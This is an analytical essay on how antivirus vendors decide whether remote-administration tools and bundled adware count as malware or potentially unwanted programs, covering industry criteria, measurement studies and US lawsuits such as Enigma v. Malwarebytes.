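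The employer's side is known only through the workers' account. RenderMan's *The Netbus in New Zealand case* (2000) reports that the two workers sued, and that the employer argued they should have known from industry practice not to install a Trojan. It also reports that at most three machines were affected. LinuxSecurity's *employees sue employer for firing over netbus* also relied on the workers and RenderMan, so it does not independently confirm the account.

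Even if Parkinson's account is accurate, his co-worker misused NetBus by installing it on someone else's machine without permission, which would have been wrong with pcAnywhere as well. Parkinson had shown it to managers as a possible support tool. The label "Trojan" made it easy to treat the two workers' actions alike. McAfee dropped the label within a year, but the co-worker had still acted without permission.

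### Radmin and riskware

The same argument arose again in 2004 over Radmin, a commercial remote-administration program. In *Norton AntiVirus 2005 treats Radmin as a Virus ??!*, a post to a security mailing list, Sowhat (2004) wrote that Symantec's antivirus program had reported `radmin.exe` as a virus named "Hacktool". Sowhat recalled that the previous year's version had labeled it only as potential malware. Trend Micro, another antivirus company, also listed Radmin as a hacking tool, but began its description by explaining that the program was "actually a commercial software used for network administration".

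Some replies repeated the accusation about NetBus. Bochan professed shock that Symantec would label a competitor's product as malware, but also asked whether Sowhat or somebody else had installed Radmin. Others welcomed the warning, since intruders used Radmin too. Todd Towles thought it safer to assume an infection and then try to disprove it, because various malware installed Radmin on victims' machines.

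Peter Kruse more usefully distinguished Radmin's server from its client. Malware had delivered the server a few weeks earlier, which might justify a warning about it. The client only lets its user control other machines, so finding it does not mean that anyone controls the computer it is on. The file on Sowhat's computer was the client, so Symantec could have avoided this false alarm by warning only about the server.

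*My Virus Checker Eats Your Remote Access Program*, a 2005 post on Tech for Nonprofits, reported that Symantec's product appeared to be deleting Radmin's files, a worse problem than the insulting label of a year earlier. Its remedy was to exclude Radmin's folder from scanning, which allowed the program to run but would also hide any malware an intruder put there. Ken, another member of the mailing list, concluded from "questionable catches" like Radmin that people would have to make some of the removal decisions.

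As a compromise, Kaspersky eventually adopted a third category, riskware, between malware and harmless software. It defines riskware as legitimate programs that malicious users can use to cause damage. The category includes remote-administration programs, password managers, file downloaders and software for monitoring a computer. In Kaspersky's alerts, the names of these programs begin with "not-a-virus", followed by a type such as "RemoteAdmin". This label describes what the program can do without implying that whoever installed it meant harm.

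Kaspersky left riskware detection off by default and let users turn it on, saying that users should decide for themselves. It had retreated from its position in 2000, when it thought an unnecessary alert would hardly bother anyone. The new default makes sense for a program like WinVNC, a remote-control tool that its developers said millions of people used, because most alerts about it would probably be false. But Kaspersky had recorded cases in which someone secretly installed WinVNC to take over a computer, and the victims had little reason to turn on the setting that would have revealed it.

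Whether a remote-administration program was considered dangerous now depended on who had installed it. Kaspersky (2016) says that a copy installed by the user or a system administrator "does not pose any threat". This is closer to a test of authorisation than the rule of 2000, and it allows for the silent installations that IT departments carry out, but it is still too generous. Kulakow's colleagues installed NetBus themselves because they thought it was AutoCAD, and the New Zealand joker worked in IT support. Intruders still persuade people to install commercial remote-management software. The installer's identity is good evidence of authorisation, but the installer also has to know what the program does and be entitled to grant the access it provides.

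An antivirus program usually can't determine who installed a file or what they understood, but it can check where the file is. Kaspersky gives the example of mIRC, a legitimate chat program whose scripting functions malware authors used to control victims' machines. Malware often installed its own copy of mIRC, usually in the Windows folder or one of its subfolders, and Kaspersky says that a copy found there "almost always" means an infection. The file may be identical to one a user downloaded to chat with friends, but few users would put it among the operating system's own files. The file's location is therefore strong evidence of an infection, even though the presence of mIRC alone is weak evidence. This check works only while intruders keep using that folder, and they can easily choose another.

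## What written criteria decided which programs were unwanted?

By 2005 the dispute over labels had spread to adware, software that makes money by showing advertisements. Adware often came bundled with a free program, and its publisher could usually point to a licence agreement the user had accepted. Security companies came to call such software a potentially unwanted program (PUP), a term for software that they do not call malware but think users may not want. Some publishers sued over these labels, which gave the companies good reason to put their criteria in writing.

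The Anti-Spyware Coalition tried to give them common criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, led the coalition, and its members included Microsoft, Symantec, McAfee, AOL and Yahoo. The Register printed the definition it settled on in October 2005. A technology counts as potentially unwanted if someone deploys it without "appropriate user consent", or if it impairs users' control over any of these:

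- material changes that affect their experience, privacy or system security
- the use of their computer's resources, including which programs are on it
- the collection, use and distribution of their personal or other sensitive information

A remote-control program is unwanted if someone installs it behind the user's back, even if it is easy to remove, or if the user can't switch it off, even if they agreed to install it. The criteria don't consider the publisher's motive. According to the Associated Press' *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks* (2005), the coalition avoided ruling on whether adware was a kind of spyware, a question that had already led to lawsuits.

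### Weighing risk against consent

The definition did not explain what made consent "appropriate". The coalition addressed this in a separate risk model, which it published in draft in October 2005. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, announced the final version on 12 January 2006 in *Anti-Spyware Coalition Releases Final "Risk Model" Document* (2006).

The model rated behaviours by the harm they could do to privacy, security and the user's experience. Installing a program without permission, intercepting e-mail and interfering with competing programs were high risks. Changing the browser's home page was a medium risk, and using cookies to collect information was a low risk.

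The model also rated consent. MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines* gives the example of bundled software, which rated high if users had actively chosen it and low if only the licence agreement mentioned it. The coalition also treated easy removal as a sign of consent, but keeping a program that is easy to remove suggests consent only if the user knows it is there.

The draft quoted in BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* acknowledged that remote control, though risky, could help support staff diagnose problems if users had proper notice, consent and control.

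The coalition gave no formula for combining the ratings, so each vendor set its own weights. In MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines*, a spokesman for the adware company 180solutions complained that this gave vendors enough latitude to make the standards "meaningless". A spokesman for the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that the aim was to clarify vendors' reasoning, and that diversity among their products was valuable.

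Other critics had the opposite worry, that publishers would avoid the listed behaviours, carry on with similar ones and then claim to be legitimate. The Anti-Spyware Coalition answered that it had left enough latitude in its definition to prevent this. But because of that latitude, a publisher could study the whole model and still not know whether a particular vendor would remove its program.

### One program, scored twice

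A vendor's own criteria show how the weighing can work in practice. EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria* draws partly on the coalition's model. EnigmaSoft makes the security program SpyHunter, which later became the subject of a lawsuit against its competitor Malwarebytes. Its analysts follow five steps:

1. They find out how the program gets onto a computer.
2. They install it and study what it affects.
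3. They measure the risk factors.
4. They measure the consent factors, from Level 1 (weakest) to Level 3 (strongest).
5. They weigh risk against consent and give the program a score from 0 to 10.

Under the criteria, consent to one risky behaviour does not count as consent to another, so a user who agrees to see advertisements has not agreed to remote control. The table applies the criteria to two copies of an imaginary remote-control program, one that the user installed openly and one that an intruder installed and hid.

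| Feature | Openly installed copy | Hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of the computer | High risk | High risk |
| Installation | Clear set-up that the user can cancel: Level 3 consent | Without the user's knowledge: high risk |
| Sign that it is running | Tray icon: Level 2 consent | Hides its windows and processes: high risk |
| Automatic start | Only if the user opts in: Level 3 consent | Without asking: no consent |
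| Removal | Standard uninstaller: Level 2 consent | No easy way to uninstall: high risk |
| Publisher's digital signature | Valid: Level 2 consent | Valid: Level 2 consent |

The hidden copy clearly belongs near the top of the scale. It still gets credit for its digital signature, which is cryptographic evidence of who published the file, because the intruder may have installed exactly the same file.

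The openly installed copy is harder to score. EnigmaSoft says that technologies are neutral and that consent can offset many risks. But it also lists remote control as a typical feature of programs that score 7 to 10, and says that its analysts usually ignore consent at that level. Read literally, these criteria give both copies a high score. An analyst could avoid this by counting the consent factors before deciding the program's level, but EnigmaSoft doesn't publish its weights or say which step comes first. It warns that it may occasionally classify a useful program as malware.

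### How later criteria differ

Vendors' later criteria are longer and more specific. McAfee (2022) tests whether users receive notice of a program's risks, consent to them and keep control of the program. Malwarebytes tightened its rules in October 2016 and publishes its criteria in *PUP Reconsideration Information*. Microsoft distinguishes "unwanted software", which denies users choice or control, from "potentially unwanted applications", which fall into listed categories such as advertising software. The table sorts examples of all three companies' criteria by the kind of evidence each requires.

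| Evidence | McAfee | Malwarebytes | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable behaviour | Hiding, disguised file names, incomplete removal | Exaggerated scan results, difficult removal | Hiding, tampering with security software, evading detection |
| Consent | Informed consent to remote control, tracking and changes to key settings | No opt-out bundling that is excessive or deceptive | Permission to install software, notice of what it does |
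| Distribution | No spam, no installation by malware, clear notice of bundled programs | No fake installers for well-known software | No bundling of other companies' software |
| Reputation | No specific test | Mostly negative feedback from users | Detection by other trusted security companies |

An analyst can check behaviour by running the program on a test machine. This also shows whether the program asks for consent, but not whether users understand the question. To apply a distribution rule, the analyst also needs to know how copies reach users, and the file may not contain that information.

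Under McAfee's criteria, a program must not let a remote user control the computer without the local user's informed consent, and the local user must be able to deactivate it. Microsoft defines a backdoor as malware that gives "malicious hackers" remote access, which doesn't much help an analyst who doesn't know who is connecting. Microsoft's rules on choice are more useful. Software must show clearly when it is active, and software that stores or transmits a user's activities should not include an option to hide that it does so.

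That last rule settles how to judge a program that is visible by default but can be hidden, a question Kaspersky left open in 2000. It is also stricter than Microsoft's own practice in 1999, when its Systems Management Server let administrators hide remote sessions from the person at the keyboard.

The two companies also differ on switching off security software. McAfee forbids it without the user's informed consent, whereas Microsoft lists it as a common example of "tampering software" and doesn't mention consent. McAfee's wording therefore more clearly allows an administrator to remove one antivirus product when replacing it with another.

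McAfee accepts some tools that it acknowledges people may abuse. It generally does not block programs that encrypt data, securely wipe disks or defeat forensic examination, provided they break none of its other rules, because some people in oppressive countries need them for protection. This judgement applies to the whole class of tools, so it also benefits an intruder who wipes a disk to destroy evidence.

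Most of these criteria refer to "the user" without distinguishing an employee from the employer who owns the computer. Microsoft makes an exception for programs that share files by torrent or mine cryptocurrency, which it treats as potentially unwanted only in enterprises. An employee may be happy to run a cryptocurrency miner on an office computer, but the employer pays for the electricity. This exception makes the rules stricter for offices, but there is no exception that loosens them for support software that an employer installs without asking each employee.

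### How common was unwanted software?

Much of the software that these rules cover spread through pay-per-install networks. A network wraps a popular free program in an installer that also offers other companies' software. Those companies pay for each successful installation, and the network passes part of the money to whoever distributed the free program. Two large studies of this trade appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2016.

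In *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero examined 19 months of records, starting in January 2013, from 3.9 million Windows computers whose owners used Symantec's products and had agreed to share data. They found at least one program from a publisher of potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) on 54% of the computers.

The researchers relied on antivirus companies to decide what was unwanted. They counted a digitally signed file as a potentially unwanted program (PUP) if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and a publisher as a PUP publisher if more than 5% of its sampled files met that test. They call their figure of 54% of computers a lower bound because they ignored unsigned programs and probably missed some publishers. But it could also be too high, since a computer counted even if no engine had flagged the particular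 program on it. One publisher on their list, IObit, had only 6% of its files flagged. The figure is better understood as the share of computers with software from publishers that antivirus companies at least sometimes object to.

For *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the installers of four large pay-per-install networks and requested offers every hour for a year, starting in January 2015. They collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 distinct products. In an average week, 59% of the software families on offer triggered a flag from at least one of 61 antivirus engines. The share ranged from 20% at the network OpenCandy to 85% at InstallMonetizer.

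Most of the researchers worked at Google, so they could use data from its Safe Browsing service. The service showed over 60 million warnings a week about software from pay-per-install networks, nearly three times as many as about malware. One person could account for several warnings, and many people presumably heeded them. Even so, Google's clean-up tool for Chrome found tens of millions of unwanted installations in a year. Pay-per-install networks distributed 14 of the 15 most common families.

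The problem affected Android as well as Windows. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) used a security vendor's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, a category that included malware in this study. These figures can't be used to judge whether the problem had shrunk since 2014, because the devices and definitions were different.

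### Following the letter of the rules

As the coalition's critics had predicted, publishers adapted. Kotzias and colleagues explain that PUP publishers avoid silent installation because most antivirus companies would then call their software malware. The networks therefore asked for consent but told users very little. In one installer that Thomas and colleagues reproduce, a user who accepted the "Express Install" option received eight additional programs. Some advertised programs were set to stay dormant for 20 days so that users would be less likely to connect the new advertisements with what they had installed.

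The networks also adapted to technical checks. When Safe Browsing began scanning executable files for unwanted software, the networks switched to ZIP archives. When Google extended the scans, they moved to less common formats, and later to password-protected archives with instructions for opening them.

Evading detection can itself be evidence that a program is unwanted. Thomas and colleagues found that 20% of the distinct offers came with instructions not to install if certain antivirus products were present. Microsoft's "evasion software" category covers programs that behave differently around security products, so a publisher can't easily comply while still evading detection. Some of the checks may have been harmless, though, because a company advertising antivirus software has no reason to offer it to someone who already has some.

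Malwarebytes responded by relying more on judgement. In *Malwarebytes gets tougher on PUPs*, Kleczynski (2016), who ran the company, explained that it was tightening its criteria because developers were working around them. The company also reserves the right to list a program that doesn't neatly match any criterion. This makes the rules harder to exploit, but a publisher who thinks the company has made a mistake will struggle to prove it.

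### Detecting every version of a program

A publisher's program can also be labeled unwanted because of what its distributors do. McAfee warns that if a program or its distributors use objectionable methods, antivirus scanners "may be unable to distinguish" the copies spread this way from acceptable ones. McAfee may then detect other versions of the program, or all of them.

Suppose a publisher offers a program on its own website and a distributor hides the same file in misleading bundles. A scanner that examines only the file cannot determine how a copy arrived. If 5% of copies came in the bundles, flagging the program would warn 19 people who had chosen it for every person who had not. If 60% did, most of the warnings would go to people who had been misled.

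McAfee's approach gives publishers a strong reason to drop dishonest distributors, or to give each distributor a separately marked version that scanners can recognise. But Thomas and colleagues point out that publishers that buy installations may not know about the deception behind them, or what else is in the bundle.

The publisher of a free tool may have even less control over how it is distributed. McAfee's criteria say that software must not be "distributed or installed by malware". A literal reading would count against the remote-control program WinVNC, because intruders secretly installed it on victims' computers. However, McAfee says only that it "may" detect other versions, which leaves room for a sensible exception.

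Such broad detection would be less necessary if records showed how each copy arrived. Symantec sometimes recorded the program that had installed a file or the web address it came from. But of the 8 billion events that Kotzias and colleagues analysed, only 90 million, or about 1%, identified the installing program. For most copies, Symantec could not have used the installing program to tell a willing installation from a deceptive one.

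A narrower rule against programs that malware installs would not have helped much either. The researchers found about 11,000 cases of well-known malware families installing PUPs, which was 0.03% of the PUP downloads for which they knew the installing program.

### When other vendors' opinions count

Microsoft treats detection by other trusted security companies as a reason to label a program potentially unwanted. As with NetBus Pro, their agreement is weaker evidence if they have copied one another's labels, and each company can then defend a mistake by citing the others.

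Suppose that each of 61 antivirus engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, and that their mistakes are independent. Nearly half of all harmless programs would then receive at least one flag, but only about 0.3% would receive four or more. The threshold of four that Kotzias and colleagues used would therefore mislabel far fewer harmless programs than the threshold of one that Thomas and colleagues used, provided the engines don't copy one another. If they do, one engine's mistake may account for all four flags.

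User feedback has its own weakness, because people can fake it. Malwarebytes counts it against a program when most of the feedback is negative, but publishers can post favourable comments themselves. Kleczynski complained of fake profiles that defended PUPs, and a competitor could just as easily use fake profiles to attack a good program.

One of EnigmaSoft's criteria is further removed from the program's behaviour. EnigmaSoft may rate a publisher as high risk if it is registered only in China, the Commonwealth of Independent States or a Non-Aligned Movement country, because Western law enforcement usually can't reach it there. A publisher that nobody can sue may well be more willing to cheat, but two programs that behave identically could get different labels because of where their publishers are registered.

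Security companies also judge their competitors' products. Thomas and colleagues found antivirus products from AVG, Lavasoft, Comodo and Qihoo in the pay-per-install networks, where the same installers could also deliver browser hijackers. No antivirus engine flagged any of the four. The researchers could not tell whether the companies themselves or affiliates had bought the installations. The engines did not flag Skype or the Opera browser either, so the result does not prove favouritism. It suggests that engines seldom flagged a well-known product just because a disreputable network distributed it.

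### Malwarebytes and PC Pitstop

PC Pitstop sold clean-up tools and security software. In December 2016 Malwarebytes began to label PC Pitstop's products as potentially unwanted. Malwarebytes (2016) published its reasons on 22 December, and PC Pitstop answered them point by point the same day.

Some of the complaints were about sales tactics. On a brand-new computer, PC Pitstop's main product, PC Matic, listed temporary files and disk fragmentation as problems and urged the user to buy it to fix them. Another product, Optimize, did the same with entries in the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. PC Pitstop replied that it had said only that the registry entries "may" cause trouble, and that a red dot beside an item meant an automatic fix was available. The test was still good evidence against the company, because a new computer should have had little to repair.

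Malwarebytes also objected that PC Matic silently created an administrator account, switched off the Windows defragmentation service and prompted users to remove the programs that keep Chrome and Java up to date. PC Pitstop did not deny any of this. It said that PC Matic needed the account to remove persistent malware, switched off defragmentation because Windows misidentified some solid-state drives, which defragmentation wears out, and installed updates itself.

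The companies therefore largely agreed about what the program did but disagreed about whether it was justified. PC Pitstop's explanation of the account may have been true, but it did not address the complaint that PC Matic had added the account without telling users. A rule requiring notice could have settled this complaint without judging PC Pitstop's purpose, because it would only require checking whether the program told users about the account.

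Other complaints were weaker. Malwarebytes criticised the lack of a working trial and a price of up to $150. PC Pitstop replied that the $150 was for a lifetime licence, and that a year's cover for five computers cost $50. Malwarebytes had also found serious security flaws, which PC Pitstop said it fixed within minutes of hearing about them. Flaws are a good reason to warn users, but they don't show that users never wanted the program, and Microsoft puts "vulnerable software" in a separate category.

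PC Pitstop believed the label was retaliation for its recent article about Malwarebytes' poor results in an independent antivirus test. It also named competitors, including AVG and CCleaner, that cleaned the registry without receiving the label. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with Malwarebytes applying the stricter criteria it had announced in October.

Malwarebytes later removed the label from PC Matic, saying that PC Pitstop had stopped using scare tactics and no longer included registry cleaning by default. This suggests that the program's behaviour did affect the decision. To answer the charge of unequal treatment, Malwarebytes would also have had to test the competing programs against the same criteria and publish the results.

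Publishers can appeal, but only to the company that applied the label. McAfee has an online form for disputing a detection, Malwarebytes gives an e-mail address for requests to reconsider, and Microsoft accepts files for analysis. All three reserve the right to change their criteria without notice. A publisher that can't persuade the company has to change its program (as PC Pitstop did), accept the label, or go to court.

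## What did the lawsuits over software labels decide?

Companies that sued over a label usually complained that it was false and that the security program had lost them customers by blocking or deleting their software. Some early suits ended before a judge ruled on either complaint. Gator, an adware company, sued PC Pitstop, which was then criticising other companies' software, and the two settled on confidential terms. In *Gator's Lawsuit*, PC Pitstop complained that Gator had exaggerated how restrictive the settlement was, but acknowledged that the dispute had led to a few changes to PC Pitstop's website. 180solutions sued Zone Labs, whose ZoneAlarm program had warned people about its adware, and then dropped the case. A lawyer for Zone Labs' parent company, quoted in BetaNews' *180solutions Drops Zone Labs Lawsuit*, said that the company had conceded nothing and that alerts depended on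 "the behavior of a program, not its name".

New.net's suit against Lavasoft did produce a ruling. New.net sold web addresses with unofficial endings such as .shop, which browsers could not find without special software. It distributed that software, NewDotNet, mostly by bundling it with other programs. Lavasoft made Ad-Aware, a popular program for finding unwanted software. The program listed NewDotNet and rated its risk "High". Lavasoft warned in the entry that NewDotNet arrived unsolicited with other applications and could break the internet connection. New.net asked a court to stop Lavasoft from distributing Ad-Aware unless it removed or changed the entry.

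In *New.net v. Lavasoft* (2003), a federal trial judge in the Central District of California refused to block Lavasoft's warnings about New.net's software. The judge held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, ruled out such an order because the warnings addressed a matter of public interest. The judge also found no persuasive evidence that the warnings were false, a preliminary finding based on sworn statements and documents from both companies.

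The judge reasoned that Ad-Aware could threaten New.net only if people had not knowingly chosen NewDotNet, since anyone who wanted it would keep it. That goes too far, because someone who had chosen the program might still delete it on seeing a "High" risk rating. The judge also had better evidence. NewDotNet sometimes arrived with another program without notice, and Microsoft and several reviewers had described the connection problems. Ad-Aware also deleted nothing unless the user told it to. In *New.net, Inc. v. Lavasoft* (2004), the same court ended the case for good, partly under a California law against suits that stifle speech on public issues.

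### Immunity for blocking

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, gave labellers another defence. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for offensive material it failed to remove, because it had chosen to filter its users' posts. An earlier ruling had cleared CompuServe, which did not filter. A company was therefore safer if it filtered nothing, and Congress wanted to reverse that incentive.

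Section 230(c)(2) protects two kinds of conduct:

- **Part A** covers a provider or user who in good faith restricts access to material that they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable".
- **Part B** covers anyone who gives other people the technical means to restrict access to such material. It does not mention good faith.

Part B suits security software, which a company supplies and a customer runs. The law refers to what a provider or user "considers" objectionable, so a company does not have to prove that the material was objectionable by an outside standard.

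Zango (formerly 180solutions), which offered films, games and music online, tested this defence when it sued Kaspersky for blocking its software. The trial court dismissed the suit, and Techdirt welcomed the ruling in *Court Rules That Anti-Spyware Companies Can Call Spyware Spyware*. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed that Section 230 protected makers of filtering software such as Kaspersky.

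Zango had waived the argument that its software was not objectionable, so the judges did not have to decide how much discretion a labeller has. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but warned that an "unbounded" reading of "otherwise objectionable" in later cases would let a company block content "for anticompetitive purposes or merely at its malicious whim".

### Enigma and Malwarebytes

Enigma and Malwarebytes had sold competing security programs since 2008, and for eight years neither flagged the other's. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes adopted stricter criteria and began to quarantine Enigma's SpyHunter and RegHunter as potentially unwanted programs and "threats". Enigma sued two days later. In December Enigma offered customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' program, and Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites as "malicious", though it later stopped.

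Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating over an earlier lawsuit. In that case, Enigma had sued Bleeping Computer, a review site, accusing it of disparaging SpyHunter in return for commissions from Malwarebytes, and had demanded evidence from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said that Enigma's programs were scareware, which frightens people into paying by presenting harmless files and browser cookies as serious problems.

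The timing is consistent with both accounts. Enigma was not the only target, since Malwarebytes labeled PC Pitstop's products under the same criteria. But PC Pitstop was also a competitor, and it too alleged retaliation.

The courts have ruled five times on whether the suit could proceed:

| Date | Court | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Trial court | Dismissed | Section 230 gave Malwarebytes immunity |
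| September 2019, amended in December | Ninth Circuit | Revived | Immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons |
| August 2021 | Trial court | Dismissed | The labels were opinions |
| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit | Mostly revived | "Malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact |
| June 2024 | Trial court | Allowed to proceed | The labels could be deceptive advertising |

All five rulings were on motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy if they were. None of the rulings decided whether SpyHunter deserved its labels or why Malwarebytes applied them.

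In 2017 Judge Edward Davila relied on the Zango case and did not examine Malwarebytes' reasons. Part B has no good-faith requirement, as Fenwick, the law firm defending Malwarebytes, stressed in *Malwarebytes Obtains Section 230 Win*.

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed. They held that Zango's case had settled who could claim immunity, but not what a provider could block or why. Congress had said it wanted to preserve a competitive market and give users more control, and the majority reasoned that users who chose a security program would not expect it to block useful software to hurt a competitor. They therefore denied immunity for blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". They rejected Enigma's request to limit "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material, and suggested that spam, malware and adware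 could still qualify.

Judge Rawlinson dissented because the law makes no exception for competitors. That is the more natural reading of its words. But the word "considers" supports a narrower version of the majority's result. Even read literally, the law would deny immunity to a company that only pretends to object to a competitor's program, because that company does not consider the program objectionable.

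Mixed motives are a harder case, and the majority did not explain how to treat a company that honestly believes a competitor's product is deceptive but is also glad to take its customers. Malwarebytes argued that it had legitimate reasons, but the majority would not resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss. A competitor can therefore defeat immunity at the start by alleging a bad motive in enough detail, and the labeller must wait until a later stage to disprove it. The law professor Eric Goldman, who had represented a group of cybersecurity law professors in the appeal, called the theory "misguided" in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

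### Fact or opinion?

Even without immunity, Malwarebytes could win if it had done nothing unlawful. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. Enigma had to show that Malwarebytes made a false or misleading statement of fact, not opinion, in commercial advertising, that the statement tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience and influence purchases, and that Enigma was harmed as a result.

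Judge Davila had considered a similar claim in March 2020, in *Asurvio v. Malwarebytes*. Malwarebytes had classified Asurvio's software as potentially unwanted, said it used "false positives", and called it "bogus" and a "scam". He dismissed the false advertising claim because Asurvio had not alleged enough to show that these statements were verifiably false rather than opinions.

In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2021), Judge Davila found Enigma's case "indistinguishable". Malwarebytes had published its criteria, so users could learn why it objected to a program and restore it from quarantine if they disagreed.

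The Ninth Circuit reversed most of this ruling, again by two votes to one, in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). The majority agreed with Judge Davila that "potentially unwanted program" is too vague to be a factual assertion. It held that only "malicious" and "threat" could support a false advertising claim, because a reasonable customer of a security company might take them to mean that the company had identified malware. Bloomberg Law's *Enigma Suit Over Malwarebytes Blocking Programs Revived Again* (2023) wrongly reported that "potentially unwanted program" could also support such a claim.

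The majority compared the labels with those in an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's five-star ratings were opinions because someone had to choose the criteria, even though the publisher said the criteria were scientific. But a manufacturer qualified for the guide's "Medal of Achievement" by meeting two specific conditions, so anyone could check whether the publisher had wrongly withheld the medal. The majority thought that calling a program malware was more like withholding the medal.

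They defined malware by its creator's intent to gain unauthorised access to a computer "for some nefarious purpose", and saw no reason why this couldn't be determined objectively. Intent can be a matter of fact, but a scanner that examines only the file often can't check it. The definition also fits this dispute poorly, because Malwarebytes said it objected to SpyHunter for frightening people into buying it.

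Judge Bumatay argued in dissent that all three labels were opinions. A glossary from the US standards agency NIST has at least 20 definitions of "threat", and Malwarebytes explained in its own manual that some programs it listed as threats were not malicious. Bumatay wrote that "calling a website malware is like calling a street address a criminal", and Malwarebytes had applied "malicious" only to Enigma's websites.

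The majority replied that Malwarebytes' program treated these detections as malware by default, and that customers had asked Enigma why its software was "being detected as malware". For a claim of deception, customers' understanding matters more than the manual's wording, because few people read manuals. Enigma would still have to prove that a substantial share of customers misunderstood.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling supports the *Asurvio* decision on the phrase "potentially unwanted", although the court did not review that case. "Bogus" and "scam" probably remain opinions too, since an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling had treated "fake" and "phony" as too subjective. The remark about false positives looks more like a factual claim, because a tester could run the software on a clean computer and count how many of the problems it reported were real.

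The Ninth Circuit also revived a claim under New York law, which makes it unlawful to damage a company's business relationships solely out of malice or by dishonest, unfair or improper means. Enigma's allegations included the automatic blocking of its programs and their preselection for deletion, as well as the labels. A company might therefore choose a label too vague to be false and still face a claim over what its software did to the program. The court permanently rejected Enigma's claim of interference with contracts, because Enigma's customers had cancelled their subscriptions without breaking any contract.

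### When is a warning an advertisement?

Back in the trial court, Malwarebytes argued that a warning inside its own product was not an advertisement. Judge Davila rejected that argument on 6 June 2024, in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes used its free version to sell the paid one, that many people saw the warnings in the free version, and that the warnings appeared beside an "Upgrade Now" button. If those allegations were true, a warning about Enigma's product could also promote Malwarebytes' product.

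The judge distinguished this from Lavasoft's case. The court in that case had compared Ad-Aware to a magazine that reviews consumer goods and found that Lavasoft was mainly concerned with secret downloading in general rather than any one program.

Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, accepted that a security company might sell more upgrades by listing competitors as threats, but thought you had to "squint" to see the warnings as advertising. The theory is more plausible than that suggests, because a free scan that finds nothing gives people little reason to pay, and each extra warning can help make a sale. Enigma similarly offered a free SpyHunter scan with a "Buy Now" link to the full version, which is close to the conduct that Malwarebytes criticised.

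Goldman had predicted in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that the trial court would dismiss the case again. Instead, in June 2024 the court allowed claims of false advertising, deceptive business practices under New York law, and interference with business relations to proceed, and gave Malwarebytes 14 days to file an answer. Nearly eight years after Enigma sued, the courts had not tested its allegations against evidence.

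### Criteria, overrides and motives

Published criteria can help a company that labels software by showing customers that the labels reflect the company's own judgement. Judge Davila accepted this in 2021. By 2024 Malwarebytes was arguing more specifically that its website explained what "threat" and "malicious" meant, so nobody could reasonably take the words to mean malware. Judge Davila thought it was too early to decide whether the explanation worked, because Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints from confused users.

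The distinction between fact and opinion also gives companies a reason to make their criteria vaguer to avoid lawsuits. A label is easier to refute when the company has published a precise test than when it relies on "judgment". Enigma's own complaint called Malwarebytes' criteria "subjective", and Bumatay used this as evidence that the labels were opinions. If companies did make their criteria vaguer, software publishers would be less able to correct their programs or appeal.

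Lavasoft's case suggests that specific warnings are better than vague labels. Ad-Aware's entry for NewDotNet warned of unsolicited installation and lost connections. Both were factual claims that New.net could have disproved had they been false, but the evidence supported them. A company that has tested a program can safely describe what it found, and customers learn more from that than from "potentially unwanted".

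A working override reduces the harm of a mistaken block. Ad-Aware left each deletion to the user. Malwarebytes let users restore a quarantined program or exclude it from future scans, but Enigma alleged that restored programs went back into quarantine when users tried to open them, and that some users struggled to change the settings. Even when an override works, the label is still false, and users who believe it have no reason to restore the program.

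A labeller's motive can remove immunity under Section 230 and help to prove interference under New York law, but it doesn't determine whether the label is true. A company could correctly identify malware in the hope of ruining a competitor, or mislabel a harmless program in good faith.

Evidence from other companies can help establish motive. In 2021 Judge Davila took note of Enigma's public statements that it had sent legal demands to several other security companies for classifying SpyHunter as a threat. If those companies had reached that view independently, Malwarebytes' objection was more likely to be sincere.

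### Does liability weaken protection?

Those legal demands also show why critics worry about liability. Bumatay warned that the 2023 ruling sent "a chilling message to cybersecurity companies", because a court might later disagree with their classifications and make them pay. Goldman considers the whole series of rulings harmful to cybersecurity. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* raises the same concern about borderline cases, where cautious companies might stop flagging real threats.

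The rule for blocking, p > B / (B + H), shows how this could happen if B is the security company's own cost from a wrong label and H is its own cost from a missed threat. If B is $1,000 and H is $9,000, the company should flag programs that are more than 10% likely to be harmful. If the risk of a lawsuit adds $8,000 to B, the threshold rises to 50%, and the company no longer flags a program that is 40% likely to be harmful. These figures are invented, but any increase in B raises the threshold. The effect may be larger in practice, because a company can also spend years defending a label that was correct.

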